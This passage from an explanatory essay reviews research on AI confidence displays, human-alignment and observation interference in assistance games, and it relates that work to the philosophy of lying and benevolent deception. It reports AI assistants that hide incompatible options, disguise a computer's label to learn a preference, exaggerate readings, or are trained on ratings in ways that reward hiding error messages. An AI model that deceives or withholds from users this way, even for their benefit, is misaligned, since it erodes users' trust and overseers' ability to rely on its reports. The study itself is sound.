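The AI is calibrated, because each column averages to the figure the AI displays for it. The doctor's judgment is also sound, since treatment helps 55 per cent of patients when her confidence is high and 45 per cent when it is low. Yet when her confidence is low, she should treat the patients for whom the AI displays the *lower* figure. The best possible rule is right for 75 per cent of patients, but a doctor whose willingness to treat never falls as her confidence or the AI's rises can be right for at most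 70 per cent.

The property missing here is *human-alignment*, which requires that when the AI's confidence and the person's own confidence are both at least as high in one group of cases as in another, the outcome is at least as likely in the first group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that with perfect alignment, some rule under which people trust higher figures more is optimal. Small violations do little harm, because the possible loss grows in proportion to the violation.

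A designer can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of *multicalibration*. When the doctor's confidence is low, the AI would display 60 per cent instead of 40, and 30 instead of 60. When her confidence is high, it would display 20 or 90. She can then treat whenever the figure exceeds 50 and be right for 75 per cent of patients. The display depends on the user, as it does in ASE, but every figure is a true frequency for cases like the one in front of her. Adapting a display to its reader therefore doesn't always require a false reading, though here the AI needs her level of confidence before she saw its advice as an input.

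The first evidence came from a larger collection of answers to the same painting, city, sarcasm and census tasks. The 2023 paper analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people. Alignment was best for the city task, which had only one violation and was also the only task in which people with advice outperformed the advice alone. But the city task differs from the others in many ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution about their conclusions until someone varies alignment within a single task.

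They did so themselves two years later in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), where 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile, and stated her confidence. She then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could change her guess.

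The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, they showed too many red cards when the pile held fewer reds than the AI's figure suggested, and too many black cards when it held more. Players in this group who had started with the wrong colour corrected themselves at a rate at least 15 percentage points lower than players in the well-aligned groups.

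That figure overstates what changing the display could achieve, because the groups had seen different evidence before the AI's advice appeared. The direct test was a group that saw the same misleading cards with recalibrated AI figures, which the researchers had fitted to the answers of 302 other players. Recalibration raised the share of best guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence of this gain was strong for players whose first guess was already the best one and weak for the others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer recalibration with more data to help more.

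Alignment may also make an adviser easier to learn from. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez consider someone who finds out after each decision whether it was right. If she has 3 levels of confidence and the AI has 100, she has to learn the right choice for 300 combinations. Under perfect alignment, she needs to learn only three thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence, and act when the AI's figure is above the threshold. The paper proves that the best guarantee on total losses then doesn't depend on how many different figures the AI can display. In tests on data from two earlier human studies, a learning program that assumes alignment could still do better when alignment was imperfect. The tests used an algorithm as the learner, so we don't yet know how quickly people would find the thresholds.

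### When users adapt to the display

Both adjustments to the adviser's confidence rely on people continuing to read the figures in the same way. *Learning to Trust* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they will. Its participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was correct from its stated confidence alone. Their predictions improved whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or less accurate when it stated higher confidence. In a computational model of this learning, participants changed their baseline trust and how strongly they responded to differences in confidence.

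This could undo the gains from inflated confidence. The 2022 participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the adviser was overstating its confidence. A person who learns that "90 per cent" means 75 will discount the figure, and if the designer responds by inflating it further, that person will discount it more. *Learning to Trust* concludes, more hopefully, that designers might be able to tolerate some miscalibration because users can correct for it.

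A tilt indicator is less exposed to the problem. The player sees how the craft responds to her thrusters, so if the indicator exaggerates the tilt by the right amount, she has no reason to correct for it. If it exaggerates too much, she can learn to discount the excess. Reddy and colleagues report that when users adapted to the assistant, this tended to improve their performance. Adaptation would cause trouble if the assistant changed its model or stopped working, and the player read an accurate indicator as if it were still exaggerated.

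Advice can also change the user's confidence, which is the starting point for multicalibration. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's displayed confidence. This improved some people's calibration. Most of those whose calibration got worse became overconfident and then rejected more of the AI's correct predictions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the AI's stated certainty affected participants' confidence in their decisions more than the correctness of its advice did. A designer who calibrates an AI for each level of a user's confidence may therefore have to recalibrate it after the user has worked with it for a while.

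Some of this work uses simulated advisers so that researchers can set the error rate exactly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, used an overconfident assistant whose settings imply that it displayed about 73 per cent confidence on average but was right about 65 per cent of the time. Language models, by contrast, convey much of their confidence through wording. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people interpret unhedged statements as confident, and that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct. An adjustment that raises expressed confidence would therefore make a model that already sounds too sure sound even more certain.

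The remaining safeguard, users checking the advice, seems weak. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that advice from generative AI raised people's confidence in both themselves and the system, but they did too little to verify it. Displaying the model's uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking how sure a language model was. Marks on individual *tokens*, the words or word fragments that a model produces, made participants agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Marks on the relations between parts of an answer led participants to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty instead.

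## Why an assistant that shares the user's goals may still withhold information

Assistive state estimation alters a display to give the user a more accurate belief, but an assistant whose goals are exactly the user's may sometimes do best by hiding information from her. Extra information never lowers the expected result for someone who makes decisions alone and makes them well, because she can always ignore it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that this reasoning can fail when two parties act together.

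### The partially observable assistance game

The game has two players, a user and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, on both players' actions and on a number θ that describes the user's preferences. Only the user knows θ, so the assistant has to learn it from what she does. In earlier analyses of such games, both players could see the whole state. In a *partially observable assistance game*, each player gets only their own observations, and each player's actions can affect what the other observes.

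An *optimal policy pair* is a rule for the user and a rule for the assistant that together earn the highest expected reward. A *best response* is the best rule for one player when the other's rule is fixed. The assistant's best response to a real user can differ from its rule in an optimal pair, because the user may not follow her rule in that pair.

In the simplest example, an assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, on a remote machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only if the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore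 reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings. Lang and colleagues had earlier found that such training creates an incentive to hide error messages, because they lower the rating.

### When one signal is a garbled version of another

To define withholding, Emmons and colleagues use an idea from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at most as informative as another if someone who had the second signal could produce the first from it without knowing the state:

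P̂(ô | s) = sum over o of F(ô | o) × P(o | s), for every state s

P is the probability of each observation o under the better signal, and P̂ is its probability under the garbled signal. F is a rule, possibly random, that turns one observation into another, and the same F must work in every state. For example, a thermometer that shows degrees is more informative than a light that comes on above 20 degrees, because the light's state can be worked out from the temperature but not the reverse. Many pairs of signals, such as a compass reading and an altimeter reading, can't be ranked this way.

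An assistant's action is *observation-interfering* if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the user a strictly more informative signal. Requiring equal effects excludes cases in which the assistant is too busy with something useful to keep the user informed.

If the assistant has no *private information*, meaning that the user's observations already determine everything the assistant observes, some optimal policy pair involves no interfering actions. In the proof, the assistant replaces each interfering action with the more informative one. The user then garbles the fuller signal herself, using F, and acts as she would have before, so the reward stays the same. She can do this only if she knows when the assistant would have interfered, which is why the proof requires the assistant to have no private information.

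### Hiding software versions that will not work

Now suppose the user asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Of ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which versions are compatible and the user doesn't. The assistant can do nothing except remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then picks a version, and both players get 1 if it works and 0 otherwise.

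If the list shows five versions and two of them are compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, the user always succeeds. Of the assistant's 1,024 possible actions, only showing the full list is free of interference, but every optimal policy pair requires the assistant to hide something. This works without any special understanding between the user and the assistant, because the user can take the list at face value.

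The incentive disappears if the assistant can send the user messages that take no time or effort to send or read, because it can show her the full list and tell her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send unlimited messages of this kind, some optimal pair of policies never involves interfering actions. But they doubt that real channels meet this condition. The user may not understand a message or know how to act on it, and reading it takes time and effort, whereas a shorter list takes her no extra time.

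Whether removing information counts as interference can also depend on what the user knows about the assistant's policy. If she knows only that the assistant removed some versions, she has lost information. If she knows that its policy is to remove exactly the incompatible ones, she can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she could not learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, in which a policy interferes only if some other policy with the same effects would leave the user better informed, given that she knows the policy. Hiding the incompatible versions is interference at the level of *actions* but not at the level of *policies*. The reverse can also happen. If the assistant knows that a door is locked, it could show the user this by visibly trying the handle, so under the second definition it withholds information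 if it doesn't try.

The main theorem is that every such game has an optimal policy pair without interference at the policy level. This restores the principle that information never hurts, as long as the user knows the assistant's policy and responds to it optimally. However, a game can have several optimal pairs, and the theorem does not rule out an assistant arriving at one that does interfere.

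### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

The user may also have information that the assistant needs. In another example, she chooses between two computers in a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether the CPUs are made by AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference, and will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

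Sometimes both computers on offer are CPU machines. If the assistant shows them as they are, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. If it makes one of them look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals the preference that matters later. In the paper's version, getting the type she favours is worth 1 now and 10 later. If she is equally likely to have each preference, the expected rewards when both computers are CPU machines are:

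| What the assistant shows | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CPU machines, as they are | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One machine disguised as a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The disguise loses her half a point now, because she picks her preferred brand only by chance, but it makes the assistant's later choice always right.

An honest arrangement would also yield 10.5. The user could pick the first machine to signal that she prefers GPUs and the second to signal that she prefers CPUs, regardless of brand. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she would have to ignore her immediate preference and both players would have to know the code. If she simply picks the machine she likes best, the assistant's best response interferes at the level of policies as well as actions. Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't help, because she is the one with the information.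 The incentive to interfere disappears if both can send messages freely. The assistant could also ask her what she prefers, but the paper is about an assistant that makes many decisions, and constant questions would be a burden.

### A short summary or a full manual

The last incentive exists even when both players know the same things. A user has to run a command with one of two options. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which identifies the better option and gives its value, or a summary, which only identifies the better option. The summary is a garbled version of the manual.

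A perfectly rational user would pick the better option either way and get 4 on average. A Boltzmann-rational user makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. If β is the number that multiplies the values in the exponential, a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the manual gives

½ × 7 × e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e / (e + 1) ≈ 3.497 + 0.366 ≈ 3.86

With the summary, the better option has an expected value of 4 every time, so she gets

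4 × e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

She is right 98.2 per cent of the time with the summary. With the manual, she is right 99.9 per cent of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73.1 per cent of the time when it is 1, and the extra errors in the second case outweigh the gain in the first.

The advantage depends on β, and in a surprising direction:

| β | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.41 | 3.07 |
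| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The summary is better only when β is above about 0.77. A user with β = 0.3 makes many mistakes, and learning that the better option is worth 7 raises her chance of picking it from 77 to 89 per cent in the case that matters most. Emmons and colleagues prove that, for a single decision, withholding a signal cannot help a user who chooses almost at random, but does help a sufficiently accurate user if the signal affects only how much better the best option is. The formal statement of the second result reverses the inequality, but the proof and the surrounding text agree with the table. In this example, the summary is never better by more than about 0.09, while the manual can be better by over 0.3. An assistant that is unsure of β therefore risks more by withholding the details than by giving them.

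In the paper's example, the user makes more mistakes with the manual because she sometimes learns from it that the choice hardly matters. A real person who has read which option is better would probably pick it even if the difference were small. The paper explains the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the burden of checking directly. Their assistant proposes a change, for example to a piece of code, and the user accepts or rejects it. The probability that she accepts is

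P(accept) = σ(κ × [value gained − ρ × g(size of the change)])

Here σ is the logistic function used for the tilt indicator, κ measures how decisively she responds, ρ measures how hard she finds it to check a proposal, and g is a function that increases with the size of the change. In the paper's illustration, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, and g is the square of the size. She would accept a change of size 2, worth 2, half the time, for an average gain of 1. She would accept a change of size 3, worth 3, only 18 per cent of the time, for an average gain of 0.55. The assistant therefore does better to offer the smaller improvement and withhold the larger one.

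An assistant that expects to make more proposals has a reason to do the opposite. Zhu and colleagues prove that the proposal that reveals most about ρ is one the user will probably reject, and in the illustration its size is about 3. Their planner accounts for both considerations. In simulations where the difficulty of checking was the main obstacle, it did better than planners that ignored that difficulty. They have not tested it with people.

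### When hiding options amounts to choosing for the user

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding products has both a benefit and a drawback. Each of five products has two attributes, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and a product is worth their sum. The user sees one attribute of every product. The assistant sees the other attribute of some of them and can hide up to four products. The user then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice from the remaining products, based only on the attribute she sees. She doesn't consider why products are missing. The researchers ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average reward in each setting.

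When the user chose almost at random (β = 0.01) and the assistant could see two products' attributes, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for her. As she became more rational, hiding products did more harm because it destroyed information that only she had. The best number of products to hide also rose with the number of private observations the assistant had. When it had none, every product it hid lowered the reward.

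For a user who always takes the visible product with the highest attribute, the expected rewards follow exactly from the rules:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees 0 attributes | Assistant sees 2 | Assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

If an assistant that saw all five attributes told her their values, and she added them up correctly, she would get about 1.48. Hiding products achieves a little over half of that improvement, so it is a poor substitute for telling her the values when the assistant can easily do so.

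Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a game in which the assistant can carry out a new plan, do nothing, or let the user, who sometimes makes mistakes, choose between the plan and the status quo. They prove that an assistant that is certain what such a user wants never does best by letting her choose. Suppose the plan is worth 3 to her, the status quo is worth 0, and she makes the right choice 95 per cent of the time. Acting at once yields 3, while asking her yields 2.85 on average. But if the assistant thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the plan is worth −3 instead, acting at once yields 0.6 on average and asking her yields 1.65.

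Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending messages carries any penalty, an assistant that is certain of the user's preferences will not consult even a perfectly rational user. They conclude that an assistant should represent its uncertainty about her preferences instead of relying on a single best estimate. In the same game, the user generally does best by reporting her preferences honestly, because the assistant uses the report only to help her.

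### Why an exaggerated reading is not interference

In the earlier illustration from the lunar-lander study, the tilt indicator exaggerated the craft's tilt by a factor of about 1.6. Under Blackwell's definition, the exaggerated and true displays are equally informative, because anyone who knows the factor can convert either one into the other. Exaggerating the tilt is therefore not interference, but it still misleads a player who reads the indicator correctly and doesn't know the factor.

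The definition measures how much information a signal carries, and a signal that is false at face value can still carry all of it. A display that halved every angle to make a pilot feel safe would therefore pass the same test, and so would one that swapped left and right. The shortened list of software versions contains only true entries but still counts as interference at the action level.

An exaggerated display does lose information if the pointer reaches a limit. With the curve from the earlier illustration, the assistant would have to show more than half a turn for any true tilt above about 100 degrees. If the pointer stops at half a turn, all those tilts look the same.

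Whether the assistant interferes also depends on what counts as an action. "Multiply the reading by 1.6" does not interfere, but "show 0.32 radians" does, because the display would be the same whatever the tilt. The policy of choosing that number from the true tilt still does not interfere. Emmons and colleagues describe a similar case in which the assistant replaces a vague temperature reading with its own better estimate. Each replacement interferes when considered alone, but the policy as a whole leaves the user better informed.

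A user who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even while the assistant interferes with what she observes. The interference makes her less certain but doesn't mislead her, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". In the lander study, by contrast, the assistant relied on participants reading the indicator in their usual way.

The definition also ignores how easily a person can use a signal. In the driving study, the assistant had only the same delayed pictures as the user, so its predicted pictures contained no new information about where the car was. They helped because they left the user with less to work out herself. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the definition similarly ignores what the user already knows. An assistant can still count as interfering if it leaves out a fact that she has already seen and that cannot have changed.

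### Persuading people who update too little

Economists study a similar problem under the name *Bayesian persuasion*, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender, such as a doctor, decides which test to run, and a receiver, such as a patient, sees the result and chooses what to do. The sender cannot lie about the result. The receiver knows how the test works and updates her belief correctly. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends the theory to receivers who update incorrectly.

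The sender and receiver may have different goals, but they need not. In the 2020 working paper, de Clippel and Zhang give the example of a doctor who wants only what is best for a patient who reacts too weakly to bad news. One of the rules they study for such a patient is

patient's belief = χ × prior belief + (1 − χ) × correct belief

The number χ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that she sticks more closely to what she thought before. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 20 per cent of patients need surgery, χ is 0.4, and the patient agrees to surgery if she thinks she is more likely than not to need it:

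| Test result | Share of patients | Correct probability | Patient's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 5% | 11% |
| Moderate | 10% | 60% | 44% |
| Strong | 10% | 100% | 68% |
| Moderate or strong, reported only as "positive" | 20% | 80% | 56% |

If the doctor reports whether the result is clear, moderate or strong, patients with a moderate result refuse surgery, although most of them need it. Everyone with a positive result agrees to surgery if he instead uses a cruder test that reports only "clear" or "positive". The cruder test is a garbled version of the finer one because it merges moderate and strong results, so a doctor who shares the patient's goals has a reason to withhold information. He would have no such reason if the patient updated her beliefs correctly, because she would accept surgery after either a moderate or a strong result.

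People who update badly aren't always easier to influence, since a receiver who never changes her mind can't be persuaded at all. De Clippel and Zhang prove that for a large class of updating rules, neither correct updating nor any particular bias is always better for the sender. A bias can even protect the receiver. In their model of a firm selling a product, a customer biased against the product may do better on average than one who updates correctly, presumably because the firm has to offer her stronger evidence.

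Under this class of rules, the receiver's belief depends only on how likely the result was in each state, not on its label. Exaggerating a tilt indicator would therefore not affect such a receiver, who would respond to what the reading implies rather than to the number shown. The doctor can influence his patient only by changing how much the test reveals.

Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that timing can also matter when receivers update too little, as the patient does. Giving these receivers information in stages often benefits the sender, though it never does when the receiver updates correctly. Much of this theory assumes that the sender already knows the receiver's bias. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) considers a sender who has to learn it, as an assistant must with a new user. If the doctor wrongly assumes that a patient updates too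 little, he will give her a cruder result for no benefit, and she will know less when she makes her next decision.

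## Whether altered input deceives the user

In the earlier lunar-lander illustration, the craft is tilted about 11 degrees, the indicator shows 18, and the player correctly believes the tilt is 11. An accurate indicator would have led her to believe it was 7. People usually object to false readings because they produce false beliefs, so it is hard to say whether a false reading that produces a true belief deceives anyone.

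### What lying and deceiving require

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) reviews the rival definitions. On the traditional one, a lie has four conditions:

- The speaker makes a statement, using words or other conventional signs.
- The speaker believes that the statement is false.
- The speaker addresses it to another person.
- The speaker intends that person to believe it.

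On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception therefore has to succeed, whereas a lie that convinces no one is still a lie. A person can also deceive without making a statement, as in Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

Some philosophers define deception more broadly. Chisholm and Feehan (1977) include keeping someone in a false belief that she would otherwise have lost. They also include preventing her from learning something true, which they call *negative deception*. Others object that this only keeps her ignorant, since a person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is not mistaken about it. A definition in Carson (2010) covers people who cause a false belief without having any view on the matter. For example, someone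 who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but convinces a friend that it is, deceives her if the bridge is dangerous.

Most of these definitions refer to intentions, and it is unclear whether an assistive program has any. But its designers do, and people can lie to one another through machines, as when a customer types false answers into a bank's cash machine. The definitions can therefore apply to what designers do through a display or a control.

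### Five kinds of altered input

A user can be right about the task, such as where her craft is, but wrong about the display or machine that helps her. The table covers these two kinds of belief separately for five kinds of assistance from earlier sections.

| Case | Is there a false statement? | Belief about the task | Likely mistake about the display or machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated tilt | Only if the reading is a number | Correct, if the assistant's model of her is right | The indicator matches the craft |
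| Predicted image | No | Mostly correct | The picture is live |
| Filtered list | No | Correct about the versions shown | The list is complete |
| Disguised choice | Yes | Wrong about the computers on offer | The label is genuine |
| Reinterpreted controls | No | Correct about where the craft will go | The craft did what she pressed |

The tilt indicator is a pointer that represents the craft by resemblance, so it makes no statement in the philosophers' sense. A digital display reading "18 degrees" would make a statement that the designers knew was false, but they would not intend the player to believe it, because they want her to believe the tilt is 11 degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a speaker tells a distrustful listener something false so that the listener will arrive at the truth. Suppose a mechanic knows that a customer halves every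 estimate. The job will take two days, so he says four, and the customer correctly expects two. Some philosophers call this an "altruistic lie", but it is not a lie under the traditional definition.

Under Carson's definition, however, a speaker can lie without intending to deceive, by making a false statement in a setting where speakers guarantee that what they say is true. A cockpit seems to be such a setting, so the digital reading would be a lie even though it gave the player the right belief.

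The comparison with the mechanic also has a weakness, because the customer knows that he is discounting the estimate, while the player doesn't know that she underreads the tilt. She presumably thinks the indicator shows the craft's actual tilt. If the designers want her to keep thinking so, they deceive her about the indicator while correcting her belief about the craft. Telling her about the exaggeration would end the deception, and the display might still work, just as a relief map makes hills easier to see even with a note saying that it exaggerates heights.

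In the driving study, the assistant filled each freeze in the video with a picture of where the car probably was. The designers believed these pictures were roughly right. If one showed a straight road where the real road bent, the driver would form a false belief that nobody had intended, which is a mistake under the traditional definition of deception. Under Carson's broader definition it could be deception, because designers who let a program draw a straight road with no information about what lies ahead resemble the person who vouches for the bridge. Drivers were also less aware of the delay, so some may have taken predicted pictures for live ones. A coloured border around each predicted picture could correct that belief without removing the help.

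The filtered list of software versions contains only true entries. According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, deliberately withholding information is deception if it leads someone to a false conclusion. The user asked which versions were available, so she will probably conclude that the missing ones are unavailable. This mistake does no harm until she relies on it for something else, such as when she tells a colleague that a missing version can't be installed. Labeling the list "compatible versions" would prevent the problem.

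Knowing the assistant's policy would also protect her from the false conclusion, and Emmons and colleagues add that she doesn't need to be certain of it. If she starts with well-calibrated probabilities for the policies the assistant might be following, her beliefs about the world will be calibrated too. But few users have well-calibrated probabilities about how software works internally.

The disguised choice is the clearest case of deception. The assistant labels a CPU machine as a GPU machine so that the user's choice will reveal which type she prefers. If the designers intend her to believe the label, it meets all four conditions for a lie, and she is wrong about the task itself. The assistant does this for her benefit, but the traditional definition has no condition about motive, so even well-meant white lies count as lies. The designers could reduce the deception by warning her that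 some labels are false without saying which, so that she would be uncertain about each machine instead of mistaken. As long as enough of the labels were genuine, she would still do best by picking the type she preferred, and the assistant would learn just as much.

When an assistant reinterprets the user's controls, the display stays accurate. The user presses right, the assistant pushes left, and she sees the craft move as she predicted. She may think that her own press was carried out, and she may go on believing that the craft has no inertia, a belief she might have given up if she had seen it drift. Chisholm and Feehan's definition of deception covers this kind of help because the help keeps her in a false belief. The designers could reply that they aimed for safe landings and that her belief was a side effect. This reply is weak for internal-to-real dynamics transfer, which relies on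 her keeping the same internal model.

Her belief is also true in one sense, since it roughly describes the craft and assistant together. It does not describe the craft alone, which matters when the assistant fails.

### Arguments about well-meant deception

In four of the five cases, the user can understand the task correctly and still have a false belief about the machine. People disagree about how much that false belief matters when someone causes it for the user's benefit.

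Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, define *benevolent deception* as deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers had concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and ignored the positive uses of deception. They quote Cockton on human-computer interaction (HCI): "Traditional disciplines have delivered truth. The goal of HCI is to deliver value."

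One of their examples is an early electronic telephone exchange that occasionally connected callers to the wrong number. Callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again, so the exchange seemed more reliable than it was. In another, a therapy robot understates how much force stroke patients are using so that they don't give up too soon. Both examples are more deceptive than the exaggerated tilt, because they give people false beliefs about their own mistakes or effort, while the tilt leaves the player with a true belief about her craft.

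The phrase "as well as the developer" covers very different motives, including that of the telephone company, which protected its reputation by letting callers blame themselves. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* contrasts benevolent deception with the designer Dieter Rams's principle that a good product doesn't try to manipulate people with promises it can't keep. The exaggerated tilt indicator meets that standard fairly well, since it is meant to help the player judge the tilt and does so.

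Roboticists have made similar proposals. Shim and Arkin (2016) use the term *other-oriented deception* for deception by a robot that benefits the person it deceives. They tested it with elderly people doing a physical and a mental task at once, and report that it can help. Isaac and Bridewell (2017), in *White Lies on Silver Tongues*, argue that robots need to be able to deceive to fit into human society, because much everyday politeness is technically deceptive. They would base moral judgment on the *ulterior motive*, a goal that takes priority over the ordinary rules of conversation, rather than on whether each sentence is true. By that standard, the exaggerated tilt would be acceptable, and perhaps even the disguised choice, if the assistant really was acting for the user.

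Good motives are a weak safeguard against manipulation, though. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, point out that an AI system that models people's minds can manipulate them for some greater good without malice, even while cooperating with them. This can happen even if the system understands what people want, and engineers could build such behaviour deliberately. Assistive state estimation already predicts what the user will believe after each possible display, which is the capability such manipulation requires.

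Critics of well-meant deception argue that it still damages trust. Some definitions of lying support them. Fried (1978) holds that a speaker who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, so a liar makes and breaks a promise at once. If an instrument panel carries a similar promise, a pilot who discovers that one indicator exaggerates has reason to doubt all the others, including the accurate ones. This harm occurs even if the exaggeration gave her the right belief.

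However, Fried's argument applies to assertions, and Chisholm and Feehan hold that lying breaches trust in a way that other kinds of deception don't. To extend the argument to displays, the critics have to show that people trust an instrument the way they trust a speaker. This is plausible for an aircraft but less so for a video game, where players expect designers to adjust what they see.

### What people object to

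Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of deception by robots. In *external state deception*, the robot misleads someone about the world outside itself. In *superficial state deception*, it appears to have a feeling or ability it lacks. In *hidden state deception*, it conceals something it has or does. Danaher considers the hidden kind the most serious and compares it to betrayal. The disguised choice is external state deception, because the user is wrong about the computers on offer. An undisclosed change to a reading or a key press is closer to the hidden kind, because she doesn't know what the assistant is doing.

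Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people about these kinds of deception. Each participant read one of three stories:

| Kind of deception | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| External state | Told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon |
| Superficial state | Complained of pain while moving furniture |
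| Hidden state | Secretly filmed while cleaning a house |

Participants objected most to the secret filming, which they also considered the most deceptive. The lie to the woman with Alzheimer's received the most approval, often because participants thought it spared her pain.

Participants were most tolerant of the one story that contained an outright lie about the world, which suggests that people care about more than whether a robot says something false. But the result doesn't show that people would object to a hidden correction of their controls, because the correction helps the user, while secret filming invades a person's privacy without helping them. To learn whether people object to the concealment or the harm, researchers would need a story in which a robot secretly helps someone. The participants were also judging short stories about other people, and might feel differently on learning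 that a machine had deceived them.

In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) apply Simone Natale's idea of *banal deception* to chatbots. This kind of deception is part of a technology's ordinary operation, and nobody may have planned it. Examples include the dots that make a chatbot appear to be typing, sympathetic phrasing, and a tendency to agree with the user. Users contribute by treating the system as if it were a person. Narwane and colleagues argue that the features that make a chatbot easy to use also mislead, so it is hard to say where assistance ends and deception begins.

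Narwane and colleagues cite a 2025 study of people's perceptions by Zhan and colleagues, in which over-simplified answers were the most frequent deceptive behaviour, at 53.64 per cent. This finding is relevant to the earlier example of an assistant that shows a short summary instead of a full manual. A summary that leaves out how much an option matters can help someone choose, but a reader who assumes the summary is complete has a false belief about it. The position paper by Narwane and colleagues presents no new data, so it is better support for the claim that the boundary is unclear than for any claim about how much harm results.

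### Dementia care and imitation bus stops

The most developed debate about altering surroundings to match a person's mistaken belief concerns people with dementia, who may believe that a dead parent is alive or ask to go home to a house that no longer exists. Some care homes have responded with bus stops where no bus comes, painted shop fronts, or 1950s-style lounges. A resident who wants to go home can wait at the bus stop until she feels calmer.

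Kirtley and Williamson (2016), in *What is Truth?*, report on an inquiry into truth and lying by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity. Its panel of 21 people, two of whom had dementia, met ten times between 2014 and 2016 and heard 18 expert witnesses. The panel arranged carers' responses in order of increasing untruth and illustrated them with Nora, a care-home resident who is looking for her dead husband, John:

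| Response | What the carer might do |
|---|---|
| Telling the whole truth | Take Nora to her room, look at photographs with her and talk about John's funeral |
| Looking for another meaning | Ask how she and John met, and find out whether she needs comfort or company |
| Distracting | Suggest tea and a walk to see the new tulips |
| Going along with | When she asks if John is still at work, reply that it is only half past two, so that makes sense |
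| Lying | When she accuses another resident of hiding John, tell her that he is at work |

The panel advised carers to start as close to the whole truth as possible and to move away from it only to avoid unnecessary distress. It reserved lies for extreme circumstances, such as preventing physical or psychological harm. The panel distinguished lying from going along with a false idea by whether the carer introduced the idea or the person already believed it.

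The philosophical definitions don't distinguish between going along with a false belief and introducing one. When the carer replies that it makes sense for John to be at work, she strengthens Nora's false belief, so on Chisholm and Feehan's definition she deceives Nora regardless of who mentioned work first. The panel avoided the word "lie" here because it found that the word's moral associations obstructed open discussion. Who introduced the belief may still matter morally, since a carer who only goes along with Nora's beliefs has less power over them than one who invents new ones.

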